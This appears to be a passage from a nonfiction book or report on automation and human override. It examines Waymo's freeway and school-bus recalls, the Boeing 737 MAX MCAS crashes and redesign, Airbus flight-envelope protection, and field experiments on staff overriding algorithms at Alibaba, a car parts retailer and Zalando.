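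Waymo took its cars off freeways and changed the software. The update improved the cars' ability to recognise construction zones, gave those zones higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the cars when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to any car that entered a zone. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

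The entries started again in the autumn. Rivers, summarising the November filing, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. There were 11 in less than six weeks, compared with 13 in the spring, but we can't tell whether the update reduced the rate without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Some news reports round this to 4,000. The figure in the July filing is 3,871 because it includes only cars capable of driverless travel on freeways.

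On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the department cited two incidents: the traffic break and, the day before it, three Waymos driving into a construction zone. A spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" by repeatedly entering zones with workers and equipment. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the department's notice, which found the "prior restriction and corrective actions" insufficient. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the faults.

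Waymo also stopped carrying freeway passengers in the rest of the country. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, two of them in California. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone entries on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and it kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. On 30 November it was still working on a fix for the closed-lane fault.

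### Did the cars fail to notice, to recognise or to obey?

A car that drives past an officer may not have detected a person at all. It may have detected a person but not recognised the officer's authority, or detected a row of cones but not recognised a closed lane. Or it may have recognised the order but given priority to something else, such as making progress. If the officer becomes hidden from view, the car may also follow the order at first and then stop following it. The right repair depends on which failure occurred, since sharper cameras won't help a car that identified the officer but gave priority to another goal.

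The published evidence about causes is uneven:

| Episode | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The cars responded to the bus, then ranked stopping below clearing the way |
| Phoenix, April 2026 | The cars didn't recognise the ramp-closure signs |
| Bay Area, 18 May 2026 | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the construction zone, or both |
| Interstate 280, 6 November 2026 | The car detected the patrol cars as vehicles, but the cause is otherwise unclear |
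| The officer at the junction | The car followed the order, then probably lost it |

School buses are the best-documented case of a car recognising an order and then overriding it. When a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, drivers have to stop so that children can cross. Waymo had also programmed its cars to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained how the two instructions conflicted. Cars that had stopped or begun to stop for a school bus calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the red lights were still flashing.

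The software already contained the instruction not to block buses, but it began to cause this fault only after a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Police issued 12 citations, and no collisions resulted. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo changed the software so that remaining stopped for a school bus took priority over clearing the way.

In this case the system prioritized consideration for other vehicles, so a designer who looks only for a bias toward faster trips would miss the problem. The repair may not have been enough. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

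There is much less evidence about the Interstate 280 incident. The car signalled, headed for an opening and hesitated, so it had evidently detected the patrol cars as objects to avoid. Barmann asks whether Waymo's cars recognise police cars only when their lights are flashing. The software may have mistaken the patrol cars for slow, erratic traffic and so failed to recognise their authority, or it may have identified them as police and looked for a way past anyway, which would be a fault in its priorities. The accounts of what the car did fit both explanations.

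The earlier recall's update may not have applied to a moving line of patrol cars. According to the filing, it improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and a line of patrol cars may have no cones or signs around it.

Waymo's public statement about the autumn entries into closed lanes referred only to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal. The June update had addressed both recognition and priorities, so the continued entries don't show which part of the update was inadequate.

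### What Waymo's crash record measures

None of this shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and according to Rivers, it has also claimed 95% fewer serious crashes. In a statement to The Robot Report about the school buses, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, but conceded that the cars' behaviour "should be better".

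The 82% is a comparison of two rates. One is the number of injury crashes involving Waymo's cars for every million miles they drive. The other is an estimate for people who drive in comparable conditions. The percentage is

1 − (Waymo's rate / human rate)

The comparison therefore depends on how well the conditions match, and Waymo carried out the analysis itself. But even if the true human rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes.

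A figure like this barely reflects what happens in rare situations. If people had four injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars had driven 250 million miles, people would have had 1,000 injury crashes over that distance, and 82% fewer would be 180. If all 13 of the construction-zone entries in spring 2026 had also ended in injury crashes among road workers, it would have been a scandal, but Waymo's total would have risen only to 193, which is still 81% below the human figure.

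The crash figure leaves out some failures. It doesn't count a car that blocks a junction for an hour without crashing, even if an ambulance is stuck behind it, or a car that tries to pass a traffic break if officers manage to stop it. The officers' improvisation keeps the incident out of the statistics, much as people's workarounds kept scores up in Overcooked.

The average is still the right figure for some decisions, such as whether to replace Waymo's cars with human drivers. In the invented example, doing so would mean 820 more injury crashes, and no plausible number of closed-lane entries would outweigh that. Deciding the narrower question of whether the cars should drive where officers or road crews have taken control requires knowing how often the cars obey those people and how often human drivers do. Hogan is sure that any human driver would have stayed behind the patrol cars, but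 he offers no data. Before the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses, but the filing doesn't give the rate.

### When a whole fleet makes the same mistake

A rare failure matters more when more cars are on the road. Interviewed by Junko Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman imagined a company whose cars get a situation right 98% of the time. With 1,000 cars on the road, that leaves 20 in trouble. He also argued that human drivers vary in how they react, whereas computer drivers "all react the same way". Engineers call the result a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables many units together.

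Drivers who fail independently and cars that fail together can have the same average failure rate. If 1,000 drivers each have an independent 2% chance of failing, about 20 will fail on any given occasion, and almost always between 7 and 33. If 1,000 identical cars all handle the same 98% of situations correctly and all fail in the other 2%, the average is still 20 failures per occasion, but on most occasions no car fails, and one time in 50 they all do. A city can work around 20 stalled cars every day more easily than 1,000 at once, particularly during an earthquake.

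Waymo's record falls between these extremes. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed thousands of dark signals successfully, so they clearly didn't all fail in the same way. But they shared a queue for remote assistance, and cars with quite different software would also have jammed if they had relied on it. The cars' entries into construction zones in the spring are more direct evidence of shared errors, since 12 of the 13 happened on two days. Cars that meet the same cones with the same software are likely to misread them in the same way, much as identical cruise controllers all amplify the same disturbances.

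Human drivers aren't fully independent either. A badly placed sign can mislead one driver after another, and a citywide traffic light failure causes gridlock among them too. But people who face something new also watch one another and adjust. Hogan describes drivers at a dark junction who nod and wave to settle whose turn it is. This can keep working when one driver makes a mistake, because the others notice and wait.

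Faults can be repaired faster when every car runs the same software. Waymo corrected the school-bus software in every affected car within 13 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. The fault had spread through the fleet the same way, in the August software release.

Koopman proposes looking for shared failures before an emergency exposes them. American airports must stage a full-scale emergency exercise every three years, with volunteers playing the casualties, and he thinks San Francisco should hold a similar rehearsal with its driverless taxis. He considers handling one dead traffic light only the minimum requirement for a car, and the rehearsal would test what happens when all the lights go out.

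## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation that repeated its command against the pilots

Unlike a driverless taxi, the Boeing 737 MAX had two pilots aboard to correct its automation. They could reverse its automatic trim with a thumb switch, but when they did, the software repeated its command five seconds later. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard.

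### What the software was for

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing's tests showed that these engines and housings pushed the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing changed the aircraft's aerodynamics and added a software function, the *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (MCAS).

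MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Its angle, called the *trim*, determines whether the aircraft tends to fly nose up or nose down when nobody is pushing or pulling the controls. Pilots adjust the trim with electric switches or by turning a wheel in the cockpit. They can also pull the control column, which moves separate surfaces called elevators, but holding a badly trimmed aircraft level takes constant force.

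The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, issued in September 2019, describes how MCAS behaved when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted:

1. If the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down.
2. If the pilot pressed the trim switch, MCAS stopped and the trim moved the way the pilot wanted.
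3. If the measurement was still above the threshold five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

Repeating the command makes sense if the angle-of-attack measurement is right, because the aircraft is still close to a stall, but if the measurement is wrong, the cycle can continue for as long as the pilot keeps correcting the trim. Indonesian investigators criticised MCAS for relying on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

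The cycle also works like a ratchet if the pilot trims back by less than MCAS has trimmed down. Suppose MCAS lowers the trim by a units each time and the pilot restores b units. After n cycles, the trim has fallen by

n × (a − b)

On the flight that crashed in October 2018, MCAS first lowered the trim from 6.1 units to 3.8, and the captain raised it to 4.7. If every such cycle had lowered the trim by a net 1.4 units, it would have reached its nose-down limit of zero in the fourth cycle.

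### Was the pilot a disturbance?

MCAS resembled a feedback controller rejecting a disturbance. It measured the angle of attack and trimmed the nose down when the angle exceeded a threshold. A pilot who trims the nose up raises the angle of attack, as an upward gust does, and MCAS responded to the angle regardless of the cause.

An ordinary controller opposes a push while the push lasts, but MCAS stopped as soon as the pilot pressed the switch, and the pilot's correction started the five-second countdown to the next command. A controller also normally stops correcting when its measurement returns to target. In October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so lowering the nose by a safe amount couldn't bring the reading below the threshold.

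MCAS had no model of the pilot. Even the off-switch robot that treated a person's answer as random assigned it a probability, whereas MCAS registered only that someone had pressed a switch. Repeated presses could have been good evidence of a faulty sensor. Suppose, for illustration, that one MCAS activation in 1,000 comes from a false reading, and that pilots always trim back against a false activation but do so against a correct one only a fifth of the time. Each correction then multiplies the odds of a false reading by five, so after five corrections the odds are about 3 to 1 in favor of a false reading. Real evidence would build up more slowly, because a pilot who is mistaken once is likely to repeat the mistake. But a designer who had given the corrections any weight would have had a reason to make MCAS stop.

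### Two flights on the same aircraft

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, on the Indonesian island of Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019), the installation test didn't reveal the error. The recommended test equipment wasn't available in Denpasar, so the engineer used an alternative method, but didn't record the readings.

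The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening. As it lifted off, the captain's *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and ran for the rest of the flight. The left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds and a pilot trimmed it back up. This happened several times before the crew realised the aircraft was trimming itself.

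The captain then disconnected the electric trim motor with two cutout switches. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again. This amounted to an experiment, and it gave the crew good evidence that the automatic trim was the cause. They adjusted the trim by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

KNKT thought that knowing about the sensor replacement "may have helped" them, FlightGlobal reported. According to The Independent, a third pilot, travelling as a passenger on the flight deck, also helped them deal with the fault. But KNKT called the captain's decision to continue to Jakarta with the stick shaker running "highly unusual". After landing, the crew reported the disagreeing instruments but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches, so they didn't pass the solution on to the next crew.

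That crew took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning. The captain's stick shaker started, the instruments disagreed, and MCAS activated when the flaps came up. The captain called for the flaps again, and extending them disabled MCAS. The pilots couldn't have known why this helped, because neither their manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. About two minutes later they began retracting the flaps again. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of retracting them.

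MCAS then started again. KNKT's timeline records 26 automatic nose-down movements in the last six and a half minutes of the flight. The crew trimmed back after each of the first 21, and most of these corrections left the trim between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. Meanwhile the first officer was answering air traffic control and reading out the checklist for unreliable airspeed. He had taken more than a minute to find it, and it was the wrong one for stopping the trim.

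The captain then asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline records no mention of the trim during the handover. The captain's steady corrections may have hidden how serious the problem was, much as Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failing system. The first officer made shorter corrections, and the trim fell quickly:

| Start of nose-down movement (UTC) | Duration | First officer then trimmed up for | Trim after nose-down movement | Pull on the column |
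|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

In all, the software trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. A final nose-down command began at 23:31:53, a second before the flight data recorder stopped. The aircraft hit the Java Sea, and all 189 people aboard died.

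Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not. The first crew had more information and another pilot to help, which partly explains the difference. Individual skill may also have mattered. In the training records of the second crew's first officer, KNKT found remarks about difficulty flying by hand and identifying the right checklist. But the same aircraft, with the same fault and software, landed safely one day and crashed the next, so the safety of the design depended heavily on which pilots were flying.

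### The Ethiopian Airlines crash

After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, ordered an addition to the 737 MAX flight manual. The new text described the repeated nose-down trim that a false sensor reading could cause. It included instructions for pilots to set the trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

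Four months later, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) records that shortly after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one peaked at 15.3. The stick shaker started, and the autopilot worked for about half a minute before disconnecting.

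At 05:40:00 UTC, with the flaps up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, from about 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain was soon pulling on the column with about 90 pounds of force. He trimmed up for two seconds, which raised the trim to 2.3. MCAS activated again five seconds after he stopped. This time he trimmed up for nine seconds, which cancelled the second activation but left most of the first uncorrected.

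The first officer twice suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They most likely switched off the motor at about 05:40:38. When MCAS issued its third command five seconds later, the stabilizer didn't move. The pilots had identified the right remedy within 40 seconds of the first activation, but the switches also cut off their own electric trim, so they had to raise the nose with the hand-turned wheel. The first officer reported that it wasn't working. Air pressing on the tail makes the wheel harder to turn at high speed, and the aircraft was flying at about its maximum permitted speed of 340 knots.

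The engines had stayed near take-off power for most of the flight. Reducing power would have helped, but the false sensor reading had also disrupted the automatic throttle without any explicit alert. Both pilots were pulling on the column at times, and the force averaged 94 pounds while the motor was off.

At 05:43:04 the captain said that pulling wasn't enough, and then "put them up". The voice recorder picked up a click like the cutout switches, and the flight data show two brief nose-up trim commands, so the pilots had evidently turned the trim motor back on. MCAS activated for the fourth time at 05:43:21, lowering the trim from 2.3 units to 1. The recordings end 23 seconds later with the aircraft more than 40 degrees nose down, and the crash killed all 157 people aboard.

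The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight had also departed from procedure by switching the motor back on. This helped the crew find the cause, and they could switch the motor off again while the aircraft was still manageable. The Ethiopian crew understandably restored the motor because neither the wheel nor the column was giving them enough control, but this also let MCAS move the stabilizer again, with fatal results.

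American and Ethiopian investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The NTSB (2022) said that Ethiopia had left the American comments out of the final report, and took the unusual step of publishing them itself. The NTSB (2023) repeated its concern that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. The first officer had 361 hours of flying experience, while the captain had more than 8,000 but only 103 on the MAX.

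### What Boeing assumed about pilots

MCAS had no model of the pilot, but Boeing's safety assessment did. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about pilots faced with an uncommanded movement of the controls. They are easier to judge next to what the three crews did:

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the movement and can counter it with the ordinary controls | The first Lion Air crew recognised it after several activations. The second crew kept countering it but didn't identify it as runaway trim |
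| This takes no exceptional skill or strength | The last recorded pull by the Lion Air first officer was 93 pounds, and the Ethiopian pilots averaged 94 |
| Pilots immediately trim away any heavy force on the column | The captain of the second Lion Air flight largely did so. The first officer and the Ethiopian captain did so only in part |
| Trained pilots follow the procedure they have memorised | The first Lion Air crew did so after a delay, the second didn't, and the Ethiopian crew did so but later restored the motor |

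The memorised procedure for a *runaway stabilizer*, in which the trim moves without a pilot's command, included using the cutout switches. But MCAS moved the trim intermittently, stopping when a pilot pressed a switch and starting again after a pause. AirInsight quotes KNKT's finding that pilots had no immediate indication linking the nose-down movement to this procedure. Their training for the MAX hadn't covered the procedure again either.

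Boeing had tested the failure with pilots in a simulator. The stabilizer moved as MCAS would move it, the trim wheel turned, the column grew heavier and the nose dropped. But the test didn't simulate the faulty sensor, so there was no stick shaker and there were no warnings that the airspeed or altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots therefore had one clear problem to solve, while the real crews had several at once. In resilience engineering terms, Boeing tested the pilots' work as imagined rather than the work the crews actually had to do.

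Based on its assumptions, Boeing classified the failure as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The category determines how demanding the requirements for equipment, procedures and training are. Designers who assume that the pilot will stop the failure quickly can therefore justify a less robust machine.

Boeing's assumptions complied with FAA guidance, which let manufacturers assume that pilots would act immediately to remove heavy control forces. According to The Jakarta Post (2019), KNKT told the victims' families that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but proved incorrect. Changing one company's software would therefore not have been enough.

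The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and didn't match the assumptions on any of them. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots, and made seven recommendations to the FAA. One asked that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure. Others asked the FAA to develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and standards for systems that show a crew which action is most urgent. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that existing ways of assessing human error were unsatisfactory.

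Not all variation between pilots is useful. The captains' nose-up trim carried information about a false sensor reading, but the short corrections late in both fatal flights didn't reflect any special knowledge. The same 2002 study found that human performance was still the dominant factor in accidents. It concluded that designers should make errors less likely and less harmful, but a design that needs the same quick response from everyone does neither.

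### The redesign and the rules since

In October 2019, Boeing announced three changes to MCAS. It would activate only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, activate only once in response to a false reading, and never command more than the pilots could overcome by pulling on the column. Boeing also promised to update the crew manuals and pilot training. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

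Each change deals with a different problem. Comparing the sensors would have prevented all three MCAS episodes, because the readings differed by 20 degrees or more. With only two sensors, the software can't tell which one is wrong when they disagree, so it switches MCAS off, which is acceptable because pilots can fly without it. If both sensors gave the same false reading, the comparison would miss the error, but the pilot's correction would still last because MCAS can activate only once. The cap on how far MCAS can move the trim protects a crew that doesn't respond as expected.

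None of the changes gives MCAS a model of the pilot's reasons, and it doesn't need one. The earlier Lion Air captain could respond to the false stall warning as long as MCAS stopped undoing his corrections.

In 2020, Congress passed a law that added requirements for safety assessments and evaluations of human factors, the ways people's abilities and limits affect their use of equipment. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the largest version of the MAX, which the FAA approved on 20 October 2026, was the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements. The approval followed nearly 1,000 test flights.

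It also started two deadlines for the other MAX models. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that a separate law requires adding an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. The enhanced system includes a synthetic value, calculated from other measurements, that the aircraft can check its two physical sensors against. New MAX aircraft need both additions from October 2027, and existing ones need them by October 2029.

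Being able to silence a false stall warning matters because the stick shaker ran for most of each of the three flights. The law lets a crew silence a distracting warning that they have found to be false, despite the risk that a pilot will wrongly silence a real one.

Progress on the assumptions about pilots is harder to measure. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls, more consistent. GAMA (2023), an aviation industry group, made 15 recommendations on human factors, including pilot response time and how to choose representative pilots for tests. That choice matters because an average response time can look safe even if a substantial minority of crews respond too late. According to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, the FAA aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times by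 the end of 2025.

### When limiting the pilot saves lives

Software should sometimes limit a pilot, despite what happened with MCAS. Many modern airliners, including the Airbus A320, have *flight-envelope protection*, software that blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. One form keeps the angle of attack below the point of a stall, however far back the pilot pulls. The accidents this has prevented are hard to count because a prevented stall usually leaves no accident to investigate.

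Air France flight 447 crashed in June 2009 after losing its stall protection. Ice had blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed probes over the Atlantic, and the flight computers dropped the protection because the airspeed data had become unreliable. A pilot then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. His input was an error that working stall protection would probably have blocked. But the crew also had trouble interpreting a series of failure messages, a problem the NTSB compared with the 737 MAX pilots' difficulties.

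Five months before that crash, a pilot improvised a landing with help from the aircraft's automated protections. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger decided he couldn't safely reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived.

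The checklist for losing both engines was written for an aircraft at cruising altitude, where the crew would have far more time. The step to start the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, came late in the list, and the crew never reached it. Sullenberger had started the unit anyway, almost at once. In its 2010 accident report, the NTSB called this critical because it secured the electrical power that kept the flight-envelope protection working.

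He needed that protection because he flew more slowly than he intended during the descent, which brought the aircraft closer to a stall. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to the stress and workload of the emergency. When he pulled the control stick fully back near the water, the software prevented a stall. The protection was still working because of his improvisation.

The investigators also found that in the last seconds, the same software damped the pilot's nose-up commands, so the nose rose less than he commanded. The aircraft hit the water while descending at about 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate assumed when Airbus certified the A320 for landing on water, and the impact badly damaged the rear fuselage. The NTSB blamed the low airspeed for much of the difficulty, and without the protection the same pull might have caused a stall. It recommended teaching pilots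 that the protection can weaken their commands at low speed, but did not recommend removing the software.

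## Staff who override algorithms in warehouses and shops

Three flights are too few to show how often pilots are right when they work against the automation. Warehouses and shops offer better evidence because staff there replace thousands of automated decisions a day, and a company can let some of these *overrides* stand and block others at random. Several companies have done this, and their results test the premise behind the concern, that people who depart from the expected pattern often know something the system doesn't.

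### How often an override has to be right

Suppose the staff of a shop override 20% of the orders that a stock program proposes. A right override gains 5, because a customer finds the product on the shelf. A wrong one costs 1, because the shop stores something that sells slowly. If a share p of the overrides are right, the average gain per order is

0.2 × (5p − (1 − p)) = 0.2 × (6p − 1)

If a right override gains a shop 1 and a wrong one loses it 0.20, the shop gains an average of 0.40 per order when half the overrides are right. It loses 0.08 when one in ten is right. The shop breaks even when one in six is right, so these staff can be wrong most of the time and still be worth listening to. If a wrong override lost the shop 5 instead, staff would have to be right more than five times in six.

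### Box sizes at Alibaba

Packers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, receive instructions from a program on which box to use for each order and how to fill it. The program is designed to leave as little empty space as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing on average.

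They distinguish two kinds of departure. In an *information deviation*, the packer knows something the program doesn't and has a better solution. The packer might know, for instance, that a padded coat won't squash down to the size in the database. In a *complexity deviation*, the packer can't or won't follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because the items fit only if all ten go in at the right angle.

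The researchers built a new program that predicts which packages a packer is likely to move to a larger box and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. They tested it for two weeks in 2018 on randomly assigned orders. According to a summary by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), the trial covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages the program targeted, the share moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, puts the possible saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

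The new program treats a packer's repeated correction as evidence, which the 737 MAX software never did. It works without knowing the packer's reasons, so predicting the switch saves time for someone packing a bulky coat whether the database is wrong or the packing plan is too fiddly. But it doesn't correct a wrong database, and if packers take larger boxes out of habit, it builds that habit into its recommendations. Packers also still made about four-fifths of the switches.

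### Merchants and car parts

Decisions to remove a product from a shop are harder to check, because nobody sees the sales it would have made. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, overcame this problem at an American car parts retailer. Its automated tool used local car registrations, the weather and sales histories to identify parts that didn't justify their shelf space. The merchants who decide what the shops stock rejected more than half of its choices.

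To test whether the merchants knew something the algorithm did not, the researchers applied the merchants' overrides in a random selection of shops and ignored them in the rest. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. Most car parts are not new, so the losses on older ones outweighed this gain.

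A plausible explanation for the difference is that the merchants had information about new parts that the tool lacked. While a car is under warranty, its owner has it repaired at a dealership, which buys parts straight from the manufacturer, so the retailer has almost no sales history for the parts of recent models. The manufacturers know which parts are selling, and the researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers talk about this all the time. The merchants also overrode the tool on older parts, for which it had years of sales data.

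A later experiment had the opposite average result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a chain of spare-parts shops change the sales forecast that goes into a stock program. This raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving the program alone.

The result may have reversed because the merchants intervened at a different stage. In the earlier trial they replaced the tool's final decision, while in the later one they corrected a forecast and the program still calculated how much to stock. The trials also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove this, but laboratory work by Flicker is consistent with it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of recent research, describes eight experiments in which Flicker's method corrected managers' forecasts for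 bias and used them to calculate orders. The method did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithms it was tested against.

The web appendix to the 2025 experiment separates the useful part of the merchants' changes from the useless part. Write ε for the error in the program's forecast and η for the merchant's adjustment. After the adjustment, the variance of the error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

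Var(η) always makes the forecast worse, because any adjustment adds scatter. The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Adjusting reduces the variance only if the covariance is below −½ var(η). In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the variance fell by about 1,770. If the covariance had been half as strong, the variance would have risen by about 300, even though the merchants would still have known something useful. Ashby's entropy formula divides a responder's variability in the same way.

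The merchants' knowledge was valuable mainly for high-margin and new products. The most profitable tenth of products, ranked by the previous year's margin, accounted for 66% of the total benefit, and the top fifth accounted for 97%. In some of the lower-margin groups, the merchants' changes lost money. For new products, merchants cut the average squared error of the forecasts from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, the error was about 2.25 with or without their changes, yet merchants changed the forecasts for roughly four in five of these products.

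### Discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, has a program that sets a discount for each product in each country. Managers can override the program by setting a lower price. They follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But an average product category contains about 39,000 items, so managers save effort by applying the same discount in every country, even where demand differs.

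*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials that blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of products. The company feared losing money, so the first trial included only the half of the overrides that the company's own forecasts rated worst. The managers didn't know about the trial. Over 15 days, blocking their overrides reduced sales of the affected products by 65% but raised profit by 237%. The profit figure probably reflects a small baseline, because with the overrides in place some of these products made money and others lost it.

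The second trial covered the whole range, about 650,000 products. Among products with an override, blocking all overrides cut revenue by 38% but had no significant effect on profit. Blocking the better half of overrides, as ranked by the forecasts, reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, although that result was not statistically significant.

Huelden and colleagues conclude that a company can use its own forecasts to keep good overrides and stop bad ones. Their evidence suggests that this filter works on average, but the company is rating managers by the same predictions they are disputing. A manager who acts on a fact missing from the model will tend to get a poor rating, and the average result doesn't show how often the filter blocks such managers. The trials, which lasted about two weeks, were also too short to capture slower benefits, such as clearing unfashionable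 stock before the season ends.

### Why overrides often do harm

The most direct case against human variability is *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They describe an insurance company that had its underwriters separately price the same set of cases. The typical difference between two underwriters' quotes was 55% of their average, while executives had expected a figure closer to 10%. Two such different quotes can't both be right, and a customer's premium depends on which underwriter handles the case.

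The losses from such errors don't cancel out, because a company loses money on a quote that is too low and loses the customer with one that is too high. Average squared error equals bias² + noise², so scatter counts exactly as much as a consistent error of the same size. Even a crude formula starts with an advantage because it gives the same answer to the same file every time.

Simple rules have often predicted outcomes better than experts. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical rules, on questions such as who would break parole. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and that experts were clearly better in only a small minority. A program can also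 improve on the people it imitates. Huelden and colleagues cite a field experiment by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, who built an automated version of a company's salespeople from their past prices and found that its recommendations raised profits.

Overrides in particular have a poor record in several fields:

- Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges deciding on bail. When they overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than chance.
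- Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. People's adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, while raising one was more likely to do harm.
- KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes an analysis of 30 million forecasts from an AI provider and a European grocer. Planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, and optimism was one reason.

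The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. It measured differences in standard deviations so that studies of different tasks could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In most of these experiments, then, someone who cared only about the measured result should have used the better performer alone.

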